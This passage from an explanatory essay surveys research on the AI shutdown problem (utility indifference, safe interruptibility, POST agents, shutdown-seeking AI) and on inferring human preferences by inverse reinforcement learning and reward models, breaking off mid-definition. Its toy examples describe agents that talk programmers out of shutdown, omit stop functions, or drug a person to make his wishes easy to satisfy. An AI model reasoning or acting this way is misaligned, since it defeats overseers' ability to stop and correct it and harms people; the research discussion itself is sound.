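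Suppose an agent assigns a utility of 10 to normal operation and 1 to shutdown, and there is a 50 per cent chance that its programmers will press the shutdown button. The agent can try to talk them out of it, which reduces the chance of a press to 10 per cent but also reduces the utility of normal operation to 9. If it leaves the programmers alone, its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1, or 5.5. If it tries to dissuade them, its expected utility is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1, or 8.2, so it tries to dissuade them.

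Utility indifference adds a compensating term to U_S, which depends on the agent's first action a:

f(a) = E[U_N if nobody presses, given a] − E[U_S if somebody presses, given a]

If the agent leaves the programmers alone, f is 10 − 1 = 9. The agent gets 10 if they don't press the button and 1 + 9 = 10 if they do. If it persuades them to change their minds, normal operation is worth only 9, so f is 8 and the agent gets 9 in both cases.

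| First action | Chance of a press | Average without f | f | Average with f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the programmers alone | 50% | 5.5 | 9 | 10 |
| Talk them out of pressing | 10% | 8.2 | 8 | 9 |

The agent still shuts down after a press, because f is then fixed and the agent can only score more by doing well on U_S. The bonus f has to be recalculated for everything the agent might do, because its prospects change as it works. If the bonus were always 9 and the agent won a lottery, normal operation would be worth far more than 10, and the agent would again have a reason to protect itself.

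### Where the compensation fails

Soares and colleagues proved that an agent with this utility function will not give up any utility to change the chance that the button is pressed. The agent therefore has no motive to persuade the programmers either way, but it also has no motive to keep the button working. If the wire to the button comes loose and mending it would lower the agent's utility from 10 to 9.9, the agent leaves the wire alone.

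The same goes for anything the agent builds. For example, it might be writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site, where adding a stop function would reduce utility by 0.01 because of the lost time. Without a stop function, the machines would keep running after the button was pressed, an outcome to which U_S assigns −1,000.

| Software | U_N without a press | U_S after a press | f | Total in either case |
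|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a stop function | 9.99 | 1 | 8.99 | 9.99 |
| Without one | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The agent leaves the stop function out. However much damage the machines would do, the compensation grows to cover it.

A stranger problem arises because the agent plans as though nobody will ever press the button. In the paper's example, the agent watches a coin toss that is worth 10 if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching is worth 5 on average. But the agent can also build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then goes unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so normal operation given no press is worth 10, and the compensation after tails is also 10. The agent therefore builds the arm. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might commit itself to doing something destructive whenever it was unlucky, so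 that the programmers would press the button.

Soares and colleagues thought the coin problem might be solved by calculating the compensation differently, based on what an action causes rather than what it would be evidence for. They were less hopeful about solving the machinery problem, since the method works by compensating the agent for whatever it loses through shutdown. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), which deals with agents whose values people replace, presents Armstrong's own version of the method, which avoids the machinery problem. According to the corrigibility paper, though, this version still makes agents act on false beliefs and accept bad gambles.

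Part of the difficulty is deciding what people want. An agent that had to put preserving its shutdown behaviour above everything else might use all its resources to check and recheck that it could still stop. It is also hard to define U_S for an agent halfway through putting up a building, because stopping the machines at once might endanger people nearby, while taking the building down safely might require the agent to stay on for days. Soares and colleagues concluded that the problem was "wide-open", and said they studied the button as a toy model and did not expect anyone to install one by this method.

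### Interrupting an agent while it learns

The 2015 agent already has a model of the world and plans with it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) considers an agent that is still learning by trial and error while people keep interrupting it. Laurent Orseau worked at Google DeepMind, and newspapers described the result as Google's big red button. What the agent learns from being interrupted is a harder problem than fitting the button.

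"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or go outside and carry in a box for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, somebody has to switch the robot off and carry it back in, so it earns nothing. If these interrupted trips count toward the average, the reward for going out falls from 1 to 0.5, and the robot learns to stay inside, though nobody intended the interruptions to teach it that.

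Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's own behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings. The agent normally follows its learned policy, π, but during an interruption it follows another policy, π_INT, such as "stop moving". An agent is safely interruptible if, despite many interruptions, π eventually chooses as well as the best policy for a world without interruptions. This means the agent learns to act as if nobody will interrupt it again.

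For this to work, some interruptions early in training must have no effect, because a robot that always stopped at the warehouse door would never learn what was outside. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the probability that an interruption takes effect start below 1 and rise slowly towards 1.

Whether a learning algorithm has the property can depend on a single term. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep a running estimate, Q(s, a), of how much reward follows from taking action a in state s. After each step they move the estimate towards a target:

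Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q among the actions available next)

Sarsa: r + γ × (the Q of the action the agent actually takes next)

Here r is the reward just received and γ is the discount on later rewards. Suppose the robot has just gone outside and later rewards are not discounted. Carrying a box is worth 1 and a forced stop is worth 0. Q-learning uses the better of the two, so it values going outside at 1, however often it rains. Sarsa uses whatever happened next, which was a forced stop half the time, so its estimate settles at 0.5. Sorting is worth 0.6, so the Sarsa robot stays indoors. Orseau and Armstrong's fix, Safe Sarsa, replaces the action the agent took with one drawn from what it would have chosen without the interruption.

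The proofs for these algorithms apply to long-run behaviour in a finite environment where the agent can always return to an earlier state, and the paper assumes the designer has chosen the right reward function. Orseau and Armstrong also proved a weaker version for an idealised learner that masters any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They offered it as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent must resist shutdown.

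However, the result covers only what an agent learns from interruptions, and an agent that expects no further interruptions has no reason to prepare for one. Orseau and Armstrong acknowledged that someone who switches a robot off at two o'clock every night would want it to put its work in order first, and they thought this might need a completely different solution.

### Five indifference methods

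*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) compared five versions of the idea on one example. A robot at the door of a concert hall gives wristbands to guests who are old enough to drink, and later serves drinks at the bar. Half the guests are adults, and judging age by appearance is right two times in three. The robot loses a point if it asks for identification. A person checks one guest in a hundred, and the robot loses a point if the check finds a mistake. At the bar, it gains a point for serving a guest with a wristband and loses one for serving a guest without.

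If the robot gives wristbands only to guests who look old enough, it averages 149/300, or about 0.5 points per guest. If it gives one to everybody, it averages 0.99, because it can sell far more drinks and the check seldom catches it. By giving everybody a wristband, the robot takes over a control that was supposed to govern what it does at the bar.

Most of the methods make the reward depend on something the robot cannot influence. Its owners can reward it according to whether the guest *would* have a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's identification. This works well at the bar but is no use for a stop button, because people want the robot to respond to an actual press. They can also reward it for drinks only when a person has checked the guest, adding a point for an adult and subtracting one for a minor. Or, if a person checks one guest in a hundred, they can cancel all rewards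 for the other 99, so that the robot behaves as though somebody checks every time. The counterfactual oracle's reward works in much the same way.

The remaining method generalizes the compensating term from 2015. The robot works for the wristband reward at the door and switches to the drinks reward at the bar. When it switches, it gets a correction equal to what it could still have earned under the old reward minus what it expects to earn under the new one. It then gains nothing from extra wristbands, so it hands them out honestly, and it still serves whoever is wearing one.

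Armstrong and O'Rourke found that an agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting this correction, so it would have no reason to keep the mechanism that makes it safe. They suggested subtracting very slightly less than the full value of the new reward, so that the agent gains a little by keeping the correction. All five methods assume that the agent's model of the world is correct. Armstrong and O'Rourke hoped that later work would go beyond indifference and develop agents that actively help people correct them.

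Outside Oxford, Holtman used the planning world from his oracle design to build an emergency stop button and a terminal through which people can improve the agent's reward function while it runs. He designed that planning world to suppress the agent's incentive to manipulate these people.

### Agents that have no preference about when they stop

Elliott Thornley was a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute when he took up the shutdown problem, so work on it continued in the faculty that FHI had belonged to. His theorems build directly on those of the 2015 paper.

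*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) sets out the main theorem, which Thornley published in 2024. It concerns an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or make a press more likely. Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive, do not depend on which other options are on offer, and favour higher chances of better results. He also assumes that the agent is indifferent to shifts of probability between equally good results, plans by predicting its own later choices, and does not care about tampering with the button for its own sake. Such an agent will reliably choose to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects without one to what it expects after one, and will cause a press if it has the opposite preference. Thornley's other theorems show that agents of this kind will often interfere with the button even when this requires some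 sacrifice, and that more patient agents will sacrifice more.

The theorem applies to an agent that prefers one of the two outcomes, so Thornley proposes an agent that has no preference between them. Lacking a preference is different from being indifferent. An extra £100 would decide the choice for someone who is indifferent between two jobs, but it probably wouldn't for someone who can't rank a career in music against one in law. Economists call preferences with such gaps incomplete.

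Under Thornley's condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), an agent has a preferential gap between any two futures in which it runs for different lengths of time. Ordinary indifference could not replace this gap. If a coin-collecting agent were indifferent between a short run with one coin and any long run, it would also have to be indifferent between a long run with one coin and a long run with two, so it would have no reason to collect coins. Armstrong's agent avoids this contradiction because its compensation changes with every action. A POST agent needs no compensation, because it prefers two coins to one whenever the running time is the same and has no preference about the running time itself.

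Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained agents to behave this way in 2026, in small grid worlds where an agent moves from square to square, picks up coins and can step on a button that makes the game longer. They scored the agents on two measures:

Neutrality = −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l)

Usefulness = Σ P(l) × (average coins at length l) / (most coins possible at length l)

Neutrality is highest when the agent makes P(l), the probability that the game lasts l steps, equal for every available length. To encourage this, training reduces the reward when the agent keeps choosing a length it has chosen before. Thorstad reports that the trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures. Cullen and colleagues extended the method to language models.

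Thorstad objects that an agent made safe in this way can achieve much less. Suppose a game lasts two steps, and an agent can collect 1 coin in that time. If it presses a button, the game lasts five steps and it can collect 10. An ordinary agent always presses the button and gets 10 coins, while the neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 5.5. Both score a perfect 1 for Usefulness, because each collects as many coins as it can in the time it has. The loss grows without limit as coins are added to the longer game, but with two possible lengths it never exceeds half of what the ordinary agent collects.

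In this game, the agent could get the missing coins only by delaying its own shutdown, so the drawback raised in the objection is the intended result of the training.

The objection is stronger when everyone wants the agent to run for longer. A care robot should recharge its battery, but an agent that is indifferent to how long it runs has no reason to.

Neutrality also gives less protection than its name suggests. When delay is simply one of the options, as in the grid world, the neutral agent takes it about half the time, which is more often than anyone who needs the agent to stop would want. The agent behaves differently if chance decides, with equal odds, whether a game ends early or late, and the agent can give up a tenth of its coins to make a late ending more likely. Doing so would lower its Usefulness from 1 to 0.9 for no gain, so a well-trained agent keeps the coins and accepts the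 odds.

### Seeking shutdown, or ranking it first

In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose giving an AI the goal of shutting down. They describe this as a tripwire, because a system that becomes able to escape human control will use that ability to switch itself off without harming anyone. The 2015 paper had already raised the main objection, that such an agent may threaten or harm people to make them press the button. Goldstein and Robinson think this is not so serious, since an agent that can reach its own off-switch will just push it. That answers the objection for an agent with access to the switch. To get any work out of the agent, however, its owners would presumably have to keep the switch out of reach until the work was done, and an agent in that position has something to gain from threats.

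*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models an agent whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences, which it must infer from signals. Every signal covers both an ordinary act and an instruction to shut down or carry on, and the agent can obey the instruction, block it or cause a shutdown itself. One of the paper's conditions is that preferences about ordinary acts and preferences about shutdown should not depend on each other.

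The non-Archimedean utilities of the title allow one consideration to outrank another, no matter how much of the second is at stake. In the building-site example, by contrast, a hundredth of a point of ordinary utility outweighed a loss of 1,000 on shutdown. If shutdown ranks first, no amount of saved time can justify leaving out the stop function. The concern is then that the agent could spend all its resources checking its own button.

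### Whether agents would resist at all

All of these proposals assume that a capable agent would otherwise resist shutdown, and in 2026 philosophers questioned the arguments for this. Alexander Turner and colleagues had proved that, for most reward functions in a certain mathematical class, the best policy tends to keep options open, which includes avoiding shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) replies that we can infer little about how an agent with its actual values will behave from a fact about most of the values it might have had.

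Thorstad makes the related point that Thornley's theorem describes what an agent wants before anyone has asked it to stop. A request to stop is evidence that something may be going badly wrong, and an agent that cares about people's wishes may generally prefer to carry on but prefer to stop once asked. He compares it to his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. Thorstad grants that an agent could be badly confused about human preferences or unconcerned with them, but he thinks the case for catastrophe needs an argument that it would be, even after an emphatic warning.

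The natural reply is to point to the agent that drugs people. It cares about people in its way and treats their protests as information about their satisfaction, but it is wrong about what it owes them, and it resists being stopped. The disagreement is therefore about how reliably training produces agents that give a request to stop the weight people intend. Thorstad is right that no theorem about utility functions settles this. Indifference was attractive because it would have made the question irrelevant, since Armstrong designed the correction for an AI whose motives nobody could read.

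No AI developer appears to use an indifference term in a deployed model. The term requires one explicit utility function for normal operation, another for shutdown, and a way to calculate the average of each, and a language model contains no such functions. Safe interruptibility is also hard to apply to language models. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether it extends to policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly instead of estimating the value of each action, and most reinforcement learning on language models uses such methods. Researchers now test directly whether language models resist shutdown. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which turns records of a model's behaviour into such tests, cites the 2015 corrigibility paper and Thornley's work.

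## Why human preferences cannot be read off behaviour alone

An AI that is supposed to help people needs information about what they want, which people are bad at writing down. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer it instead. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by starting with a policy, usually a person's observed behaviour, and looking for the reward function behind it. An AI could then pursue the same goals more skilfully than the person does. At FHI, Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot determine the reward function, even with complete information about everything the person would ever do.

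### From actions to rewards

Every version of the method needs an assumption about how wants turn into actions. The simplest is that people always choose what is best for them. A more forgiving assumption, noisy rationality, is that people choose better options more often:

P(a) is proportional to exp(β × Q(a))

Here Q(a) is the reward the person can expect after taking action a, and β sets how reliably they choose well. Suppose a man accepts nine in ten biscuits his colleagues offer him. With β set to 1, an observer using this formula would conclude that accepting a biscuit is worth ln 9, or about 2.2 points, more to him than refusing one. That conclusion is wrong if he is on a diet and regrets every biscuit. The formula allows for random slips, but he makes the same slip nearly every time, so watching him for longer only makes the observer more confident in the wrong conclusion.

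*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Nobody would conclude that she wanted to lose sleep and then be late. Researchers can write a particular bias into a model of human behaviour, as Owain Evans and colleagues did for people who give too much weight to the near future. But if they pick the wrong bias, an AI can infer the wrong preferences. If it attributes the student's lateness to impatience, for example, it might infer that she enjoys long nights of writing and delete her draft so that she can write it again.

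### One person, five explanations

The general problem is the subject of Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They define a planner as any rule that takes a reward function and returns a policy. A person's planner contains all their skill, forgetfulness and bias. A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with a policy π if

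p(R) = π

The AI observes π and has to work out both p and R. Armstrong and Mindermann made this as easy as they could by assuming that the AI already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation would teach it nothing.

Say the man with the biscuits faces only two situations. In the shop he buys fruit and leaves the biscuits on the shelf. At work he takes the biscuit. At least five explanations fit this perfectly:

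| Explanation | Reward in the shop (fruit / biscuits) | Reward at work (refuse / take) | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dieter with a weakness | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | Picks the higher reward, but always takes a biscuit within reach |
| Fully rational | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | Picks the higher reward |
| Fully anti-rational | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | Picks the lower reward |
| Indifferent | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Buys fruit and takes the biscuit, whatever the rewards are |
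| Biscuit lover who shops backwards | −1 / 0 | −1 / 0 | Picks the lower reward, but always takes a biscuit within reach |

The fully rational explanation gives a point to whatever the man does and nothing to anything else, so it fits any behaviour. The anti-rational one reverses both the rewards and the planner, and the two reversals cancel out. The last row applies the same double reversal to the dieter.

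An AI designed to help him would treat him very differently depending on which row it assumed was true. It would keep biscuits away from the dieter but continue offering them to the rational man at work. It would try to bring about the opposite of everything the anti-rational man does. It would have no reason to do anything for the indifferent man, and it would fill the biscuit lover's cupboards with biscuits.

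The same trick works for any reward function R, however strange, because R can be paired with a planner that ignores it and always returns π. This is the whole proof that behaviour places no restriction on the reward function, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it trivial. Drawing on earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues, they add that whatever an AI does in this state of ignorance, its loss under some possible reward function is at least half the worst possible loss. For instance, if one of two options is worth 1 and the other −1, an AI that doesn't know which is which can toss a coin. On average it will score 1 point less than the better option, where the worse option would score 2 less.

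Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. Doubling every reward, for example, does no harm because it doesn't change what is best. Other ambiguities disappear if the AI can watch a perfectly rational agent in enough environments. But the ambiguity between planner and reward remains however many environments the AI sees. Armstrong and Mindermann compare it to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

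### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring simple explanations. For example, infinitely many curves pass through the same ten points, but if a straight line fits, it is a better guess than a zigzag. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference, known as Occam's razor, is not enough to infer human preferences from behaviour. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object.

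Any compatible pair already contains the policy, because applying the planner to the reward function gives π. That takes one short instruction, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π. The absurd pairs are also easy to build out of π. For the indifferent man, a programmer takes the program for π, adds an instruction to ignore the reward, and sets the reward to zero. So for every compatible pair (p, R),

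K(absurd pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c

where c is a small number that covers the extra instructions. Reversing a planner and its reward function takes two minus signs, so the complexities of the dieter and of the biscuit lover who shops backwards also differ by at most c. Simplicity can't tell what a person wants from its exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann then conjecture that the right pair is probably much more complicated than the absurd ones, in which case a preference for simplicity would count against it. The right pair would have to specify how strong every bias is. For example, when people have just thought about the last digits of their social security number, those digits affect how much they will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An indifferent planner can be specified from the behaviour alone. People's judgements about what is irrational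 also vary between cultures, and even one person's judgements vary with the order of the questions, which suggests that the judgements contain information that the behaviour does not.

The conjecture is the weaker half of the argument. A complicated pair can still be the shortest way to generate a person's behaviour, if the behaviour does come from wants passing through a faulty planner. The shortest program for the man's behaviour might then include his wish to avoid biscuits, and the absurd pairs, which reuse that program, would be slightly longer. But this would be a thin margin to rely on. The pair in which he loves biscuits and shops backwards would be only a few symbols longer than the pair in which he is dieting, and which was shorter could depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their own result also needs a "reasonable" language, since somebody could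 invent one in which the right pair is the single symbol 0, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

The proof also applies only to this measure of simplicity. Rohin Shah, who republished Armstrong's informal version of the argument, noted that it suggests but doesn't prove that regularisation, the machine-learning practice of penalising complicated models, would fail too. Counting running time along with program length doesn't remove the problem, because a planner that ignores the reward runs about as fast as the policy it copies.

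An AI can still predict people's behaviour, since all five explanations make the same correct predictions about the man with the biscuits. The problem arises when the AI tries to help him do better, because it must then separate what he wants from what he does.

### How people manage it

People work out what others want every day, and mostly agree. The man's colleagues, for example, may well know that he wishes they would stop offering. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to human observers too, so people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which reward functions are likely. People hardly notice making these assumptions, but like most social skills, they are hard to write into a program.

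An AI that asks people what they want still has to interpret their answers, because an answer is behaviour too. A planner that ignores the reward can produce the words "I wish I hadn't eaten that" as easily as it can eat the biscuit. To treat the words as evidence, the AI has to assume something about when people are honest and know their own minds. Most people would accept such an assumption for a remark about biscuits, but it is less safe for answers about, say, their motives for giving to charity.

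One reader of Armstrong's informal version thought a few obvious examples would eliminate the absurd pairs. He had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, so he presumably preferred the sandwich. Armstrong agreed that each example rules out many reward functions, but expected that many others simpler than the right one would remain. He thought that by the time someone had added enough examples, they would have written out the right reward function by hand. The reader was not persuaded. How much one has to assume is partly an empirical question.

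### Learning biases from data

Shah and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, ran such an experiment to test whether a program could learn a person's planner from data instead of having a researcher guess it. They first assumed that people plan in the same way across similar tasks. This is not enough, since the AI could still infer that the person is minimising the opposite reward in every task. So they tried two additional assumptions, one that the AI is given the true rewards for some of the tasks, and the other only that the person is close to rational.

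The "people" were simulated walkers on a grid where some squares carried rewards and others carried penalties. An overconfident walker took short paths past dangerous squares. A short-sighted one went for a nearby reward and missed the larger one further off. Another set out for the large reward but gave in to a smaller one on the way. A neural network modelled how the walker planned. When the rewards were given for some tasks, the network first learned the walker's planning from those tasks, and the program then searched for the rewards that would explain its behaviour in the others. When no rewards were given, the program learned the planner and the rewards together, with a penalty that kept the planner close to rational.

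Learning the planner could give better estimates of the rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this worsened the estimates far more than the learning improved them. An exact algorithm with a slightly wrong model of rationality did better. Shah and colleagues concluded that for the foreseeable future AI systems would need to combine learning with what people already know about human biases. The inaccuracy came from the networks available in 2019, so the experiment is weak evidence against the approach in the long run. It does support the theorem's practical lesson, since even the most data-driven version needed an assumption to tell a goal from its opposite.

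### Armstrong's plan to synthesise preferences

Armstrong looked for his own assumptions in people's internal reasoning. An appendix to the 2017 paper describes Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand, although Bob has been betting with great confidence. She calls his bet. She may want his money and think, based on the odds, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and think from his confidence that he has the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same action. Someone who could inspect her reasoning would see whether she had used the cards or Bob's behaviour to estimate her chances, provided they knew which parts of her brain represented which.

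In 2019 Armstrong turned this idea into a research agenda. Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which people supply the right assumptions and the AI does most of the inferring. The agenda's basic unit is the partial preference, a person's mental comparison of situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich or poor. Armstrong proposed to count these comparisons as the person's preferences, which he acknowledged is a normative assumption. The theorem does not apply to this assumption because the comparisons are part of how the brain works, not of the person's behaviour.

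The AI would collect partial preferences by asking short hypothetical questions, weight each one by how strongly the person feels it, and extend them to situations the person has not considered. It would then put them on a common scale and add them up. People also have preferences about their preferences, and these change the weights. Suppose the man's wish for a biscuit has a weight of 3 and his wish to be healthy has a weight of 2. If he also wants to be less greedy, and this halves the weight of the biscuit wish to 1.5, the utility function favours refusing the biscuit. Armstrong wanted the process to produce a utility function because he expected it to stay stable if an AI modified itself, which people's raw preferences probably would not.

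The questions have to be short because an AI that learns from people can also change them. Armstrong and Mindermann had shown why it might do so. Suppose an AI is 99 per cent sure that a drug would override a man's real wishes and 1 per cent sure that his wishes under the drug would be genuine. It expects 10 points if it leaves him alone. Drugging him would earn 2,000 points if his new wishes are genuine, because they would be extremely easy to satisfy, and nothing if they are not. The expected value of drugging him is 0.01 × 2,000, or 20 points, so the AI drugs him. A small doubt about which explanation of his behaviour is right can be enough to cause this if the AI can choose how he ends up behaving.

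Armstrong gave the plan a little over a 10 per cent chance of leading to a safe AI. He acknowledged that it did not specify how to combine the preferences of different people, and that a selfish person's utility function would be selfish. He also expected that if an AI told people what they really preferred, they would almost inevitably disagree. One critic asked how a machine could extend a wish for more happy experiences to every possible universe without first knowing which physical systems have experiences. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning could not yet do this.

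In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Stuart Armstrong tried the procedure on a simple agent with contradictory preferences. Working through the example made him suspect there was a cleaner way to combine partial preferences. By 2022, when AXRP interviewed him for *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, his work centred on the problem of extending concepts to new situations.

### How much behaviour can identify

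Mindermann did his part of the 2017 work at FHI, although the paper lists him at the Vector Institute in Toronto. Joar Skalse, who was at Oxford's Department of Computer Science and at FHI, later studied how much of the reward function remains hidden when the observer does know the planner.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) group together all the reward functions that would produce the same data. Some ambiguity is harmless, so they also group together the reward functions that would serve a given purpose equally well. The data are good enough for that purpose if any two reward functions that fit the data also serve the purpose equally well. They prove that if a summary of behaviour is too ambiguous for a purpose, anything computed from that summary is too ambiguous as well.

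One harmless kind of ambiguity is called potential shaping. It gives every state s a number Φ(s) and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose a woman walks home from work, later rewards are not discounted, and Φ is 5 for the park and 0 everywhere else. She now gains 5 points when she enters the park and loses 5 when she leaves it. Every route home has the same total as before, so her routes cannot reveal whether her reward function includes these points. This ambiguity doesn't matter, because an AI with either reward function would recommend the same routes.

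Another kind of ambiguity is harmless until the environment changes. Suppose a person crosses an icy bridge and slips half the time. The average reward is 5 whether the reward function gives 10 for staying upright and 0 for slipping, or the reverse, so a planner that maximises average reward behaves identically under both. If the council then grits the bridge and nobody slips any more, crossing is worth 10 under the first reward function and 0 under the second. An AI that had learned the second might remove the grit so that people slip again. This is a problem for the method because part of the appeal of learning a reward function, instead of copying behaviour, was that the reward function should carry over to new environments.

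All of this assumes that the observer's model of the planner is correct. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask what happens when the model is slightly wrong, as any simple model of a human being will be. They build on two of their earlier papers. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concerns whether the inferred reward function is equivalent to the true one, and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) measures how far apart the two are. For perfect rationality and two versions of noisy rationality, Skalse and Abate derive exactly how a person's behaviour can depart from the model without leading the observer to false conclusions about the reward.

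A small error about how much a person discounts later rewards can cause a large error about what she wants. Suppose a woman multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9 for every step she has to wait. She will then be indifferent between 1 point now and 194 points fifty steps from now. An observer who assumes 0.95 will conclude that the later prize is worth 13 points to her, so an error of about 5 per cent in the discount factor puts the estimate of the prize off by a factor of 15. Real people's preferences are even harder to infer, because psychologists have found that their discount rate changes with the length of the wait.

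Irrational behaviour sometimes reveals more about a person's preferences, though. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational walker avoids a hole whichever of two nearby rewards is larger, so an observer can't tell which one he prefers. An over-optimistic walker takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about his optimism learns more. According to Skalse and Abate, *Human irrationality* also found that a wrong model of the person can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that these errors shrink as the model improves. This finding is more hopeful than the 2017 theorem, but it depends on someone having a better model.

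Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper, published after FHI had closed, discusses Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem as earlier work on the same problem. It lists both researchers only under Oxford's Department of Computer Science, so this part of the research had stayed in Oxford, in another department.

### Reward models trained on comparisons

The developers of language models mostly learn rewards from comparisons. People called labellers see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, is

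P(labeller prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the scores. This is noisy rationality with two options and β set to 1. If labellers prefer A nine times out of ten, the gap between the scores is again about 2.2. So the method has a normative assumption at its core, which is that labellers tend to pick the better answer and that their mistakes are random. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. If many labellers do this, the reward model will score confidence as a good quality in itself, just as the observer in the biscuit example took a weakness for a preference.

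Comparisons leave the absolute level of scores open, which is harmless because adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly treats a reward model as a proxy, not an absolute measurement. But *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that scores are comparable only between items connected by similar comparisons. If labellers compare poems only with poems and programs only with programs, the data don't determine whether a good poem should outscore a good program. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) observes that a single label also doesn't show why the labeller made that choice. The model has to infer from similar cases whether the reason was accuracy, tone or length.

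The labellers may also disagree with one another. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise comparisons cannot reveal what different types of labeller want, however much data there is. For example, suppose half the labellers rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst and the other half rank them C, B, A. Labellers then split evenly on every pair. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. But B is everyone's second choice and the obvious compromise in the first case, and A is in the second. A developer could tell the two cases apart by asking for rankings of all three answers, but not from the pairs alone.

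Developers have largely worked around these problems without solving them. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book on the method, practitioners aim to improve a model's performance on particular skills and do not measure how well it matches particular values. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) likewise separates the question of which reward a dataset yields from whether that reward is good to train on. A developer can answer the second question by testing the trained model, without finding out what the labellers wanted. Such testing works well for code that either runs or doesn't. For advice or persuasion, the test is usually another person's judgement, so the developer has to make an assumption about that person too.

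*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) questions whether preferences are the right target for alignment. It argues that preferences leave out much of what human values contain, and that a single utility function ignores the possibility that some values cannot be weighed against each other. Armstrong's agenda was open to this objection from the start because it puts every preference on a common scale and adds them up.

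## Model splintering and the company founded to solve it

Armstrong's plan to synthesise a utility function would have expressed people's preferences in the concepts they use today, but a concept can later split into several. In *Generalised models*, a sequence of posts he began in 2020, Armstrong imagined that Homer had programmed an ancient Greek AI to increase people's honour. Homer's audience would have thought of honour as a single thing, but it has since split into reputation, personal integrity, chastity, vengeance and several other ideas, and the AI couldn't tell from its instruction which of them to increase. Armstrong called this model splintering, and he expected it to happen to happiness next. The happy people we know also have friends, reasonable health and a continuous sense of identity, so nobody has had to decide whether a being without that sense of identity could be happy.

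### Splintering, extrapolation and distribution shift

Armstrong wrote many of the later posts with Rebecca Gorman, an AI researcher who went on to found a company with him. In one post, they distinguished four ideas they had previously conflated. Suppose an AI's reward rises as the concentration of some gas in the atmosphere falls, as measured by detectors around the world. If the AI learns to tamper with the detectors, the readings no longer match the concentration, which is model splintering. Because the reward was defined by the readings, it no longer represents what people wanted, which is value splintering. Concept extrapolation addresses model splintering by carrying a concept over from one model of the world to another. Value extrapolation does the same for a goal, which here would mean working out that people cared about the gas itself.

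Machine-learning researchers already called a change in a system's inputs "distribution shift". One reader of the 2020 post argued that splintering was a different problem. If a program learns to tell cats from dogs using only black cats and white dogs, it will probably go by colour and fail when it meets a white cat. The program's inputs have changed but its model of the world has not, so the reader suggested keeping "splintering" for changes a learning system makes to its own model. Armstrong replied that a lesson from one case might well apply to the other, and he later described a continuum from a car in a new colour to a revolution in physics, which made the idea very broad. Another reader asked how it differed from underspecification, an existing term for training data that many models fit equally well, and there was little difference between the two in the experiments that followed.

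### The formal version

Armstrong defines a model as a set of three things,

M = {F, E, Q}

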